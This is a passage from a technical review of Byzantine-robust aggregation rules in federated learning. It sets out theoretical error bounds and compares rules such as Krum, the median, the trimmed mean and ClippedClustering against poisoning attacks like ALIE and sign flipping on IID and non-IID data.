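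They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the terms the two rates share. These terms are the effect of the malicious clients and the sampling error that would remain if one honest party held all the data. The extra 1/n term in the median's rate comes from skewed gradients.

| Federation | (M/K) / √n | 1 / √(nK) | 1/n, median only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hospitals with 3,000 examples each, 5 malicious | 0.0046 | 0.0041 | 0.0003 |
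| 1,000 phones with 20 examples each, 10 malicious | 0.0022 | 0.0071 | 0.05 |

The extra term hardly matters for the hospitals but dominates for the phones, so the trimmed mean has the better theoretical guarantee when clients hold few examples. However, it needs the stronger assumption that gradients are sub-exponential, meaning that extreme values become exponentially rare as they grow. The median needs only a bounded variance and a bound S on the absolute skewness, E|X − μ|³ / σ³.

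These theorems do not reach neural networks. The one for the median requires

M/K + √(d × log(…) / (K − M)) + 0.47 × S / √n < 1/2

where the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The middle term alone forces K − M above 4d × log(…). For the digit-reading network, that is more than 6.6 million honest clients even if the logarithm is only 1. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its full error bound grows in proportion to d.

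### Why a rule needs memory

In a time-coupled attack, malicious clients coordinate small pushes across rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that every training procedure that ignores earlier rounds diverges under some attack of this kind, however good its aggregation rule is within one round. They also proved that training converges if clients send momentum and the server applies any rule that meets their definition of robustness.

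A calculation shows how momentum helps. Suppose each client sends

new momentum = (1 − a) × old momentum + a × gradient

With a = 0.1 and independent noise in each round, the standard deviation of an honest client's momentum settles at √(a / (2 − a)) ≈ 0.23 times σ, the standard deviation of a single honest gradient. The ALIE attack on 20 clients shifts each parameter by 0.25σ. To stay equally well hidden among momentum vectors, the attacker has to shrink the shift to 0.06σ.

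Momentum averages away noise, which changes from round to round. It cannot average away a lasting difference between one hospital's patients and another's.

### The floor on non-IID data

Suppose four honest clients send 1, 1, 1 and 6, where the 6 comes from a client with rare data. An attacker controls a fifth client, which copies the 1. The honest average is 2.25. With no defence, the server takes the plain average and gets 2.0, which is closer to the honest average than the 1 returned by the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

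The server receives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 and knows that at most one client is malicious. Those numbers fit two situations:

| Who is malicious | Honest average | Error if the server returns 1 | Error if it returns 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client that sent 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A client that sent 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Any rule that uses only the updates must return the same result in both situations, because the updates are the same. More rounds do not help if the clients keep sending the same values. The server could return 1.625, halfway between the two honest averages, and be wrong by 0.625 either way. But if it always returns the midpoint, an attacker can move the result as far as it likes by sending a larger value, such as 6,000 instead of 6. To tell the situations apart, the server needs other information, such as a root dataset that contains some of the rare cases.

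The standard definition of robustness turns this into a theorem. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced it in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), and Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, restate it. A rule is (f, κ)-robust, where f is the number written M here, if for every set of K updates and every choice S of K − M of them

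‖result − average of S‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the updates in S from their own average)

The inequality must hold for every S because the server has no way to identify the honest clients. If κ is small, the result stays close to the honest average relative to how much the honest clients' updates differ. If the updates in S are identical, the right side is zero and the rule must return their common value. A robust rule must therefore return 1 in the example, and plain averaging has no finite κ.

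When the rule returns 1 and the 6 is honest, the squared error is 1.25² = 1.5625. The average squared distance of 1, 1, 1 and 6 from 2.25 is 4.6875, so κ must be at least 1/3. The same argument works for any federation. Put K − M updates at 0 and M at 1. A robust rule must return 0, but if M of the zeros are malicious, the honest average is M / (K − M), and dividing the squared error by the variance gives

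κ ≥ M / (K − 2M)

With five clients and one attacker, the limit is 1/3, which the example meets exactly. With 20 clients, the limit is 0.06 for one attacker, 0.5 for five and 4.5 for nine.

The floor carries over from one round to the whole of training. Chen and colleagues assume that honest clients' gradients differ from their average by at most G² in mean squared distance, at every possible model:

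(1 / (K − M)) × Σ ‖gradient of client k − honest average gradient‖² ≤ G²

They then construct problems on which the squared gradient of a model trained with a fixed step size never settles below M × G² / (K − 2M), unless the model never moves. The malicious clients in these problems train exactly as honest ones would. More examples and more rounds do not lower this limit, because G² measures real differences between clients, whereas on IID data Yin and colleagues' error disappears as each client collects more examples.

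A fixed G is a strong assumption. If one client's loss is w² and another's is 2w², their gradients are 2w and 4w, and the gap between them grows without limit as w moves away from zero. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore lets the gap grow with the length of the average gradient, which covers more learning problems and brings the theory closer to experimental results.

### How close the rules come to the floor

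We can use the known limits on κ to check whether theory ranks the rules. The table gives the range that contains each rule's true κ for 20 clients. The limits for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues, whose robustness proof needs only K > 2M. The upper limits for the other rules come from *Fixing by Mixing*. The lower limit for the two medians follows from Bareilles and colleagues' example for Krum, in which 11 updates are at 0 and 9 are at 1, because both medians also return 0 there.

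| Rule | 1 attacker among 20 | 5 attackers among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 to 0.35 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 0.9 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 9 |
| Krum | 0.9 to 6.2 | 1.5 to 8.7 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging K − M updates | 0.22 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then Krum | 0.06 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 26 |

With one attacker, the trimmed mean provably has a better worst case than Krum or either median. With five attackers, all the ranges overlap, so the theory does not establish which rule is best.

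*Fixing by Mixing* also introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, a step before aggregation in which the server replaces each update with the average of the K − M updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. Theorists call mixing followed by Krum optimal because its κ is at most a constant times M / (K − 2M), and so falls towards zero as attackers become rare, unlike the κ of Krum alone. But the constant is large, and with five attackers the combination has a guarantee about three times weaker than Krum alone. In the example, mixing turns 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 into 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2.25. The last value happens to be the honest average, but Krum still selects 1.

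The gap is wider for complete training runs. Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the average squared gradient approaches 90 × κ × G². For the trimmed mean with 5 attackers among 20, that is 405 × G², while the lower bound is 0.5 × G². Both bounds are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 800, so they are almost no help in predicting accuracy. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, say that methods with optimal guarantees have often worked in practice because long updates were clipped before aggregation. Clipping at a fixed length helps against some attacks but can make others worse.

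### The price when nobody attacks

A robust rule can introduce error even when every client is honest. If the same five numbers, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, all come from honest clients, the true average is 2.0. A rule built to tolerate one attacker must still return 1, because the 6 could have been malicious.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that this cost is general. The more malicious clients a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. If A is the number of malicious clients the rule allows for, then with no attacker present

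κ ≥ A / (K − A)

For 20 clients, the limit is 0.05 when A is 1, 0.33 when A is 5 and 0.82 when A is 9. The trimmed mean meets it exactly. The coordinate-wise median has no setting for A, so its value for 20 clients is always 0.82, the limit for nine attackers, even when at most one is expected.

The worst case requires lopsided data, where a large group of clients agree and a small group is far to one side. If honest updates are spread evenly around their average, the median and the trimmed mean are both close to it, and the error almost disappears. The theorem proves that no design can avoid the error on all data, but the error may be negligible in a given federation.

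### Guessing the number of malicious clients

Most rules need a value for A, which the server has to guess because it doesn't know M's true value. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when that guess is wrong.

If A is too low, the error has no limit. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, two attackers each send −20, and the trimmed mean drops only one value from each end. One −20 remains, and the result is −4.25. If the attackers sent −2,000 instead, the result would be about −499. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge when A is too low, from any starting point and with any constant step size.

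If A is too high, training still works but the floor rises to

A × G² / (K − M − A)

With 16 clients and 4 attackers, the factor in front of G² is 0.5 if the number of attackers is guessed correctly and 1.4 if the guess is 7. Chen and colleagues tested this with a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, using 16 clients and attackers that sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Assumed number A | No attackers, alpha 0.1 | No attackers, alpha 10 | 4 attackers, alpha 0.1 | 4 attackers, alpha 10 |
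|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

A server that allows for only three of four attackers loses 43 points at alpha 0.1 and 50 at alpha 10. Allowing for one too many loses 5 points at alpha 0.1 and almost nothing at alpha 10. A server that has to guess should therefore guess high, particularly if its clients hold similar data. On very uneven data, though, assuming seven attackers when there are none loses 22 points.

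The results also depart from the theory in one place. At alpha 0.1 with A set to 4, accuracy is 6 points higher with four attackers than with none, although the floor formula gives a higher value with attackers (0.5 against 0.33). The attackers' random noise is probably the reason, because it fills many of the extreme positions that the trimmed mean discards, so fewer honest values are lost. An attacker who copied common updates, as in the example of 1 and 6, would leave the rare honest values at the extremes, where the trimmed mean would discard them.

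Some rules avoid guessing M. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, choose the point z that minimises the sum of penalties on its distance to each update. Each penalty grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold T and linearly beyond it. A very large T gives the plain average and a T near zero gives the geometric median. For updates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, a threshold of 1 gives 1.25.

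On IID data, this rule nearly matches Yin and colleagues' best possible rate when the malicious share is small. T depends on the noise in honest updates rather than on M, so the server has to estimate that noise. The guarantee also holds when clients' data differ moderately. But with a fixed T the rule has no finite κ, because one outlier still moves the result slightly when all honest clients agree. Norm bounding with a fixed bound has no finite κ either, so a rule can fail this definition of robustness and still be useful.

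### Rounds with a malicious majority

Most of these theorems assume full participation. If a server instead picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and 20 of the 100 are malicious, the attackers form a majority in about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 98%. In that round, no rule that sees only the ten updates can protect the model from attackers who can send anything.

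In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) have the server store the latest momentum from every client. In each round, the server refreshes the entries of the clients it picked, shrinks all the old entries slightly, and applies the robust rule to the whole collection. The malicious share of the rule's input therefore always equals the share among all clients, whoever takes part. Otsuka and colleagues prove that this method converges, and in their experiments it trained stably with 20% malicious clients and 10% participation, where earlier methods failed.

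The more strongly clients' disagreement grows with the gradient, the smaller the malicious share must be for the proof to hold. Stored momentum is also a good substitute for a fresh update only if the client took part fairly recently. The method therefore suits a federation of known clients that return regularly. With a million phones, most of which take part once, the server's entries would be mostly empty or outdated, and storing them would take about 6.7 terabytes even for the small digit-reading network, at four bytes per number.

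### Millions of parameters

The bounds on κ measure honest disagreement by adding up the variance over all parameters, so an attacker may use the whole total in one direction. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, use a stricter yardstick:

‖result − honest average‖ ≤ β × √λ

Here λ is the largest variance of the honest updates along any single direction. For the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the bound on β grows with √d. Earlier rules that kept β roughly constant took time proportional to at least d², which is impractical for a neural network.

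Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, keeps β roughly constant, and its running time grows almost in proportion to K × d. As in DnC, the server removes updates that lie far out along the direction in which the updates vary most, but it repeats this until the variance stops changing much. Approximating that direction with a fast randomised method saves most of the computing time. RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering with 1,000 parameters and over 300 times as fast with more than 8,000. It also countered all ten attacks tested.

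The theorem assumes that fewer than one client in twelve is malicious, which allows one among 20. In experiments, the rule still worked when 20% of clients were malicious. The guarantee is also weaker in small federations, because λ is the variance in the actual sample of honest updates. If the noise is equally strong in every parameter, 15 honest updates of the digit-reading network have a λ of about dσ² / 15, and √λ is about 333σ. ALIE's shift of 0.25σ in every parameter has a total length of 322σ, so a bound of about 333σ probably does not exclude the attack. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might reach its goal without biasing any single step by much.

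### Attackers who can only corrupt data

All these guarantees allow for an attacker who can send anything, but a defence designed for that attacker can be less accurate than plain averaging when the real attacker is weaker. If four honest clients send updates of 1, 1, 1 and 6, their average is 2.25. The median returns 1 whatever a fifth client sends, an error of 1.25. The plain average of all five updates has a larger error only if the fifth client sends less than −4 or more than 8.5. An attacker who can flip labels but must then train normally may be unable to produce such an update.

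*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves a general version of this. When clients' data differ enough, plain averaging has a smaller error under label poisoning than the robust rules the paper analyses. The result covers realistic training with momentum and noisy gradients, but it assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the update itself.

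Most of the theorems above also concern how well the model fits the honest clients' training data, whereas users care about new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* reports that earlier theory predicted data poisoning and arbitrary updates would harm performance on new data equally, although experiments kept finding arbitrary updates worse. An earlier version of that work, *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025), shows that arbitrary updates do more harm even when both attackers use their strongest attacks, and confirms this numerically on convex problems. It suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. These proofs could restrict an attacker who can send anything to poisoning data, and the plain average may be the better rule against data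 poisoning.

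## Two controlled comparisons on IID and non-IID data

The theorems don't settle which robust rule is best, because the ranges of possible error overlap and the worst case may never occur. Experiments can compare the rules directly if nothing else changes between runs. One research group produced two such comparisons, Li and colleagues' 2023 study and the larger *Blades* benchmark. In both, rules that work well on IID data can collapse on non-IID data, sometimes even with no attacker present.

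### Eight rules and twenty clients

In their 2023 study, Li and colleagues simulate 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, and all 20 take part in every round. They train a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10. In the IID version, each client gets a random twentieth of the images. The non-IID version uses an alpha of 0.1, which leaves every client without some classes. Training lasts 6,000 rounds under FedSGD, or 600 rounds of 50 local steps under FedAvg.

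They compare plain averaging with Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, centered clipping, clustering, their own ClippedClustering, and AutoGM, a geometric median that also adjusts the clients' weights. The attacks are random noise, label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE, and both weak (ε = 0.5) and strong (ε = 100) IPM.

### What the rules cost without an attacker

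The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when every client is honest. AutoGM scored much like Krum and is left out.

| Rule | IID, FedSGD | IID, FedAvg | Non-IID, FedSGD | Non-IID, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.35 | 80.19 | 81.15 | 63.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.06 | 80.76 | 80.98 | 62.98 |
| Clustering | 81.80 | 80.15 | 79.37 | 61.45 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.58 | 79.71 | 76.83 | 62.52 |
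| Centered clipping | 82.21 | 80.01 | 53.44 | 63.39 |
| Median | 78.78 | 80.74 | 10.00 | 57.62 |
| Geometric median | 63.25 | 72.93 | 17.09 | 27.95 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 72.04 | 10.00 | 27.09 |

On non-IID data under FedSGD, Krum and the median reach 10% accuracy, which is chance, while plain averaging reaches 81.15%. Both rules discard most of the information the model needs to learn classes that only a few clients hold. Under FedAvg, the median comes within 6 points of plain averaging, but Krum is still 36 points behind.

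*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also reports lower accuracy with Krum in a ten-client simulation with no attack. Krum reached 60.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.31% for plain averaging. The median and the trimmed mean each scored less than one point below plain averaging.

The trimmed mean's good scores in the table are probably misleading. On MNIST without an attack, it matches the accuracy of plain averaging to two decimals in all four settings. Removing even one value from each end would almost certainly have changed some of those figures, so the rule probably removed nothing when there were no attackers. The operator of a real server does not know whether there are attackers, and trimming honest values can hurt accuracy at alpha 0.1, as Chen and colleagues found.

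Centered clipping also produced an odd result on non-IID data under FedSGD, scoring 53.44% without an attack but 80.23% against weak IPM. The attack is unlikely to have improved training by 27 points. Li and colleagues report a single score per combination, without error bars, so even large differences in the non-IID columns could be partly due to chance.

### What the rules achieve under attack

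This table averages each rule's CIFAR-10 accuracy over the six attacks, with 5 malicious clients among 20.

| Rule | IID, FedSGD | IID, FedAvg | Non-IID, FedSGD | Non-IID, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.8 | 42.3 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.3 | 71.4 | 10.0 | 39.7 |
| Clustering | 52.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| ClippedClustering | 67.1 | 75.8 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| Centered clipping | 29.6 | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
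| Median | 37.7 | 72.5 | 10.0 | 37.2 |
| Geometric median | 46.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| Krum | 52.0 | 69.5 | 11.3 | 25.1 |

Robust rules are worth using on IID data under FedAvg, where the median scores 30 points higher than plain averaging. On non-IID data under FedSGD, the median scores 24 points lower than plain averaging. ClippedClustering has the highest average in every column, but it averages only about 40% on non-IID data.

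An average over attacks gives each one equal weight, even though results vary widely between attacks. Noise and strong IPM reduce plain averaging to 10% accuracy in all four settings. Weak IPM barely harms it, because the attack only shortens the average update. On non-IID data under FedSGD, plain averaging reaches 79.44% accuracy against weak IPM, while the trimmed mean drops to 10%. The trimmed mean discards extreme values from honest clients with rare classes and keeps malicious values, which lie nearer the middle.

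Centered clipping probably did worse than it could have. On IID MNIST under FedSGD, its accuracy was within 0.01 points of plain averaging's, both with no attack and under four of the six attacks. This suggests that its clipping limit was too high to affect most updates.

The training algorithm matters because it changes how much honest updates agree. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of honest updates. Under FedSGD the values varied widely, and many were negative even on IID data. Under FedAvg on IID data, the updates pointed in almost the same direction. If the gradient hardly changes over 50 local steps, the part of the update that clients share grows 50-fold, while the random part grows only about 7-fold (√50). ALIE relies on random variation to disguise its malicious updates, and FedAvg leaves much less of it relative to the shared part. Against ALIE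 on IID CIFAR-10, plain averaging reaches 10% accuracy under FedSGD and 78.10% under FedAvg.

Honest updates agree less on non-IID data because local steps do not cancel lasting differences between clients' data. Local steps also make sign flipping more harmful, because the malicious client trains in the wrong direction for 50 steps and sends a very large update. Under sign flipping on IID CIFAR-10, plain averaging reaches 57.62% accuracy with FedSGD but only 10% with FedAvg.

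ALIE sometimes improves a rule's accuracy. On non-IID MNIST under FedSGD, Krum's accuracy rises from 78.57% without an attack to 93.82% under ALIE, and the geometric median's rises from 57.59% to 93.74%. This is probably because an ALIE update is the honest average with a small shift. When clients' data differ greatly, that update is closer to the honest average than any single honest client's update, so a rule that selects it benefits. A paper that reported only the accuracy under ALIE would make Krum look robust here.

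### Why clipping helped against one attack and failed against another

ClippedClustering is the same as clustering, except that the server first shortens long updates. On IID CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, this step raises accuracy from 10% to 81.32% against strong IPM but lowers it from 77.48% to 10% against ALIE.

Strong IPM updates point away from the honest average, so a rule that groups updates by direction should exclude them. But honest updates under FedSGD often point in partly opposite directions too, and the grouping may occasionally go wrong. Suppose that in one round the larger group contains all 5 malicious clients and 10 honest ones whose average is g. Without clipping, the result is

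(10g − 5 × 100g) / 15 ≈ −33g

One such round in 6,000 could ruin the model. Clipping keeps a malicious update no longer than a typical honest one, so an occasional mistake does limited damage. Li and colleagues also attribute clustering's failure to the length of the malicious updates.

They do not explain the collapse against ALIE. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so given the same updates, both rules would form the same groups. The difference must start with the weight each update gets within the chosen group.

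When noise makes up most of an honest update's length, an ALIE update with a shift of 0.25σ is only about a quarter as long. The clipping bound is the median of all lengths received so far. If lengths stay steady during training, all 5 malicious updates and about 5 of the 15 honest ones are shorter than the bound. The server therefore shortens about 10 honest updates and no malicious ones, which gives the attackers more weight whenever they are in the larger group.

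The effect in one round is small and may not account for a fall of 67 points. ALIE also reduced plain averaging, Krum and the median to 10% on this task, so a small change may have been enough to make training fail. Allouah and colleagues report that clipping at a fixed length has had similarly mixed effects elsewhere.

### Batch size, malicious share and an adaptive attack

Because ALIE depends on noise, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on IID CIFAR-10 under FedSGD with batches of 64, 128, 512 and 2,500 images. The largest batch, a client's entire dataset, cuts the noise to about a sixth of its level at 64 but requires 39 times as much computation per step. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean, AutoGM, centered clipping and ClippedClustering all improved with larger batches, but only ClippedClustering reached acceptable accuracy.

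One experiment varied the share of malicious clients on IID CIFAR-10 under FedAvg. A single weak-IPM client among 20 lowered the accuracy of Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM by about 10 points. Centered clipping and clustering were vulnerable to noise, sign flipping and strong IPM from one client. The median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering tolerated most attacks better, but ClippedClustering grew weaker against label flipping as the malicious share rose. With 5 malicious clients flipping labels, its accuracy was 63.07%, the lowest of all the rules and below the 69.45% of plain averaging.

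The attack that Li and colleagues designed against ClippedClustering was more damaging. Under FedSGD on IID data, ClippedClustering tolerated up to 15% malicious clients with little loss, but training became unstable above 25%. On non-IID data, the model already diverged at 15%. FedAvg helped on IID data, where the MNIST model converged at every share of malicious clients tested, but on non-IID data training still failed to converge above 15%.

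Accuracy sometimes stayed high even when an attack had damaged the model. In one non-IID MNIST run with 15% malicious clients, the model's loss, a measure of error that also reflects its confidence, passed 100,000. Accuracy was still 92%, because it depends only on which class gets the highest score. An attack that hardly changes accuracy could therefore badly affect an application that uses the model's probabilities, such as medical risk estimation.

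### *Blades*: more clients, newer rules

For *Blades*, Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials with six rules, six attacks and three datasets. The rules are the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering. The attacks are those from the 2023 study plus Min-Max. The datasets are CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing) and UCI-HAR (motion data from phones worn by 30 volunteers). Each volunteer is a client, so the differences between clients in UCI-HAR are natural rather than simulated. The picture datasets have 60 clients. The malicious share ranges from 0 to 40%, and every client again takes part in every round.

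DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering, the three newer rules, generally did better than the three classical ones. But the training algorithm again changed which attacks worked. On Fashion MNIST under FedSGD, sign flipping had little effect on any rule, even with 30% malicious clients. Under FedAvg with 20 local steps, it defeated four of the six rules with 15% malicious clients. ALIE and Min-Max were strong under FedSGD but much weaker under FedAvg.

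DnC's failure was the most surprising because, in its original evaluation on IID data under FedSGD, it was reported to be robust with up to 20% malicious clients. On Fashion MNIST under FedAvg, it failed against 5% sign-flipping clients (3 of 60). It probably failed because it looks for outliers along a single direction. Each sign-flipping client trains in the wrong direction on its own data, so the malicious updates may be long but point in different directions. If so, DnC would remove the most extreme one and could miss the others.

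*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) appears to contradict this. With 25% sign-flipping clients on IID Fashion MNIST, DnC kept 85.69% accuracy, but plain averaging kept 83.91%, so the attack was weak. Flipping only the sign of the finished update leaves its length unchanged, and with a quarter of clients malicious, the average still points in the right direction. Attacks with the same name can therefore differ greatly in strength.

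SignGuard, which had looked among the best rules, measures the proportions of positive and negative signs in updates. It withstood the ordinary versions of ALIE and Min-Max because their proportions are unusual. Li and colleagues then altered the attack by inverting half of the signs while keeping the share of positive ones normal, and this one change was enough to get the updates past SignGuard.

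Zhang and colleagues list DnC and SignGuard as designed for FedSGD, so *Blades* tests them outside their intended setting when it uses FedAvg. That is a fair test of whether someone could use them in an ordinary federation, but it does not show that the original results were wrong.

Some failures in *Blades* came from unstable training rather than from the aggregation rules. Four rules broke down on Fashion MNIST when only 10% of clients sent noise. Li and colleagues found that honest clients' gradients had become enormous, a problem known as gradient explosion. Limiting the length of gradients made training more stable, as did batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. If a benchmark uses a fragile network, readers may therefore blame the aggregation rule for a problem that ordinary training techniques can reduce.

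### Momentum and privacy noise

*Blades* also tests the theoretical advice that clients should send momentum. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ALIE with 20% malicious clients, in percent.

| Rule | No momentum | Server momentum | Client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.50 | 59.92 | 85.88 |
| ClippedClustering | 73.19 | 41.52 | 83.06 |
| DnC | 68.63 | 50.04 | 83.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.69 | 41.32 | 81.72 |
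| Median | 27.85 | 14.29 | 52.22 |

Client momentum raises the accuracy of every rule by 10 to 24 points, because it reduces the variation among honest updates that makes ALIE's malicious updates hard to detect. Server momentum averages the results of successive rounds after the malicious shift has entered them. The shift points the same way every round, so averaging does not remove it. When only 10% of clients were malicious, server momentum raised the accuracy of every rule except the median by about 2 points, which suggests that it is harmful mainly when the attack is strong.

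Plain averaging performs best in every column of this table. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of momentum and share of malicious clients that Li and colleagues tested, and it beat ClippedClustering in all nine. This fits how ALIE works, since the attack moves the average less than it moves the median.

The 2024 study in which sign flipping was weak independently supports the point. With 25% malicious clients on IID CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 84.76% accuracy under the ALIE attack. It beat five of the seven existing robust rules tested, including Multi-Krum at 44.26% and Bulyan at 53.30%. SignGuard reached 88.11%.

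ClippedClustering's 73.19% in *Blades* also contrasts with its collapse to 10% in the 2023 study. *Blades* uses a different network, a ten-layer ResNet, and has 12 malicious clients among 60 instead of 5 among 20. ALIE's standard formula gives nearly the same shift for both client counts, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the network may matter as much as the aggregation rule.

Privacy noise has the opposite effect to client momentum. In differential privacy, random noise limits how much anyone can learn about a single person's data from an update. A smaller privacy budget, called epsilon, means more noise. On Fashion MNIST under ALIE, noise at an epsilon of 100 made almost no difference. At an epsilon of 1, with 10% malicious clients, the accuracy of all the rules fell nearly to the level of random guessing. If noise doubles the spread of honest updates, an ALIE attacker can double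 the shift, while the useful part of each honest update stays the same. A federation that needs both strong privacy and robustness therefore has to test them together.

### When plain averaging beats the robust rules

In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in 496 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times and reported the median result, so chance affects their results less than those of the 2023 study. In most experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round. The table gives percentage accuracy on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10.

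| Attack and malicious share | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 10% | 74.58 | 73.20 | 70.34 | 49.49 |
| Label flipping, 30% | 66.81 | 59.01 | 54.13 | 41.02 |
| Label flipping, 50% | 36.40 | 31.84 | 27.59 | 29.41 |
| Sign flipping, 10% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 70.96 | 61.00 |
| Sign flipping, 30% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 60.62 |
| Sign flipping, 50% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 59.13 |

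Against label flipping, plain averaging performs best at every share of malicious clients. Eslami Abyane and colleagues suggest that robust rules cannot distinguish updates made unusual by an attack from those made unusual by uneven data. Against sign flipping, where malicious clients also multiply their updates by ten, only Krum, of the four rules, still works at the two higher shares.

The evidence favours plain averaging against label flipping on only some non-IID data. In the 2023 study's label-flipping tests, plain averaging beat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on non-IID CIFAR-10 under both training algorithms. On non-IID MNIST under FedAvg, however, the trimmed mean reached 93.03% and plain averaging 87.02%. In the 2025 simulation, where half of the ten clients flipped labels, plain averaging (31.78%), the median (33.22%) and the trimmed mean (33.23%) were nearly equal on CIFAR-10.

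Random selection probably explains why the median works against 10% sign-flipping clients and fails against 30%. With 30 malicious clients among 100, attackers outnumber honest clients among those selected in about 39 of 1,000 rounds. With 10 malicious clients, the chance of even one such round in the whole run is about 3%. Krum can still work with a malicious majority in this attack because multiplying the malicious updates by ten also puts them ten times as far apart, so the honest updates are still the closest to each other.

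Eslami Abyane and colleagues also used brain scans from six medical centres to train a model that recognises Alzheimer's disease. Every centre took part in every round. Without an attack, plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean all reached about 75% accuracy. Krum's accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, perhaps because it kept choosing among the same six centres, whose scanners and patients differ. Under sign flipping, plain averaging fell to 34%. At the smallest malicious share, the median and the trimmed mean stayed above 70%, and Krum was somewhat less accurate. When half the centres were malicious, Krum still reached 67%, while the median and the trimmed mean fell to 34%. As long as most centres were honest, any of the three robust rules would have protected a small group of hospitals against sign flipping much better than plain averaging.

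Since the best rule changed with the attack, Eslami Abyane and colleagues had the server apply all four rules in every round and keep the result with the best accuracy on validation data. This method was best, or statistically tied for best, in 9 of 12 cases, but training took about 50% longer. The server also needs clean validation data, which many federations may not have.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested mostly newer rules with 30 clients and non-IID data, and similarly found that no single defence was best throughout. Using 100 held-out examples to choose among the rules each round avoided the worst failures, though it was not always the most accurate option. They then designed an attack that increased the damage by 5 to 15% compared with earlier attacks.

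### Independent tests of ClippedClustering

Li and colleagues produced both the 2023 study and *Blades*, and they also invented ClippedClustering, the rule that does best overall in both. Inventors usually know how to set up their own method well, while a competing rule may run with poor settings, as centered clipping probably did. Having invented the rule does not make their results wrong, and they published its failures, built an attack against it and released their code.

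Other groups' comparisons have tended to leave out ClippedClustering. The 2024 study that included DnC and SignGuard did not test it, and neither did Yue and colleagues. *Enhancing Federated Learning Through Secure Cluster-Weighted Client Aggregation* (2025) includes AutoGM and clustering without clipping, but not ClippedClustering. The evidence for its lead therefore still comes from its inventors' experiments.

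Yue and colleagues tested FreqFed, which, like ClippedClustering, groups updates by the angle between them. It failed against an attack that pushes at right angles to the direction of recent training, even with only 10% malicious clients. FreqFed's clustering algorithm can put a small number of malicious updates in the honest group, which Yue and colleagues regard as a general weakness of clustering defences. ClippedClustering uses a different clustering algorithm and limits the length of updates, so it might do better, but this would need testing.

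### What small simulations can show

A simulation with twenty clients can disprove a claim that a rule is robust in general. For example, if Krum scores 10% on non-IID data with no attacker, that result shows the rule can fail. Small simulations also help isolate causes, because researchers can change the batch size or the training algorithm and keep everything else fixed.

They are less useful for predicting how often a rule would fail in a large federation. Yue and colleagues class Li and colleagues' experiments as cross-silo, and the results apply most naturally to a group of organisations that all take part in every round. Even in such a group, the clients' data would differ in more ways than a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 can reproduce.

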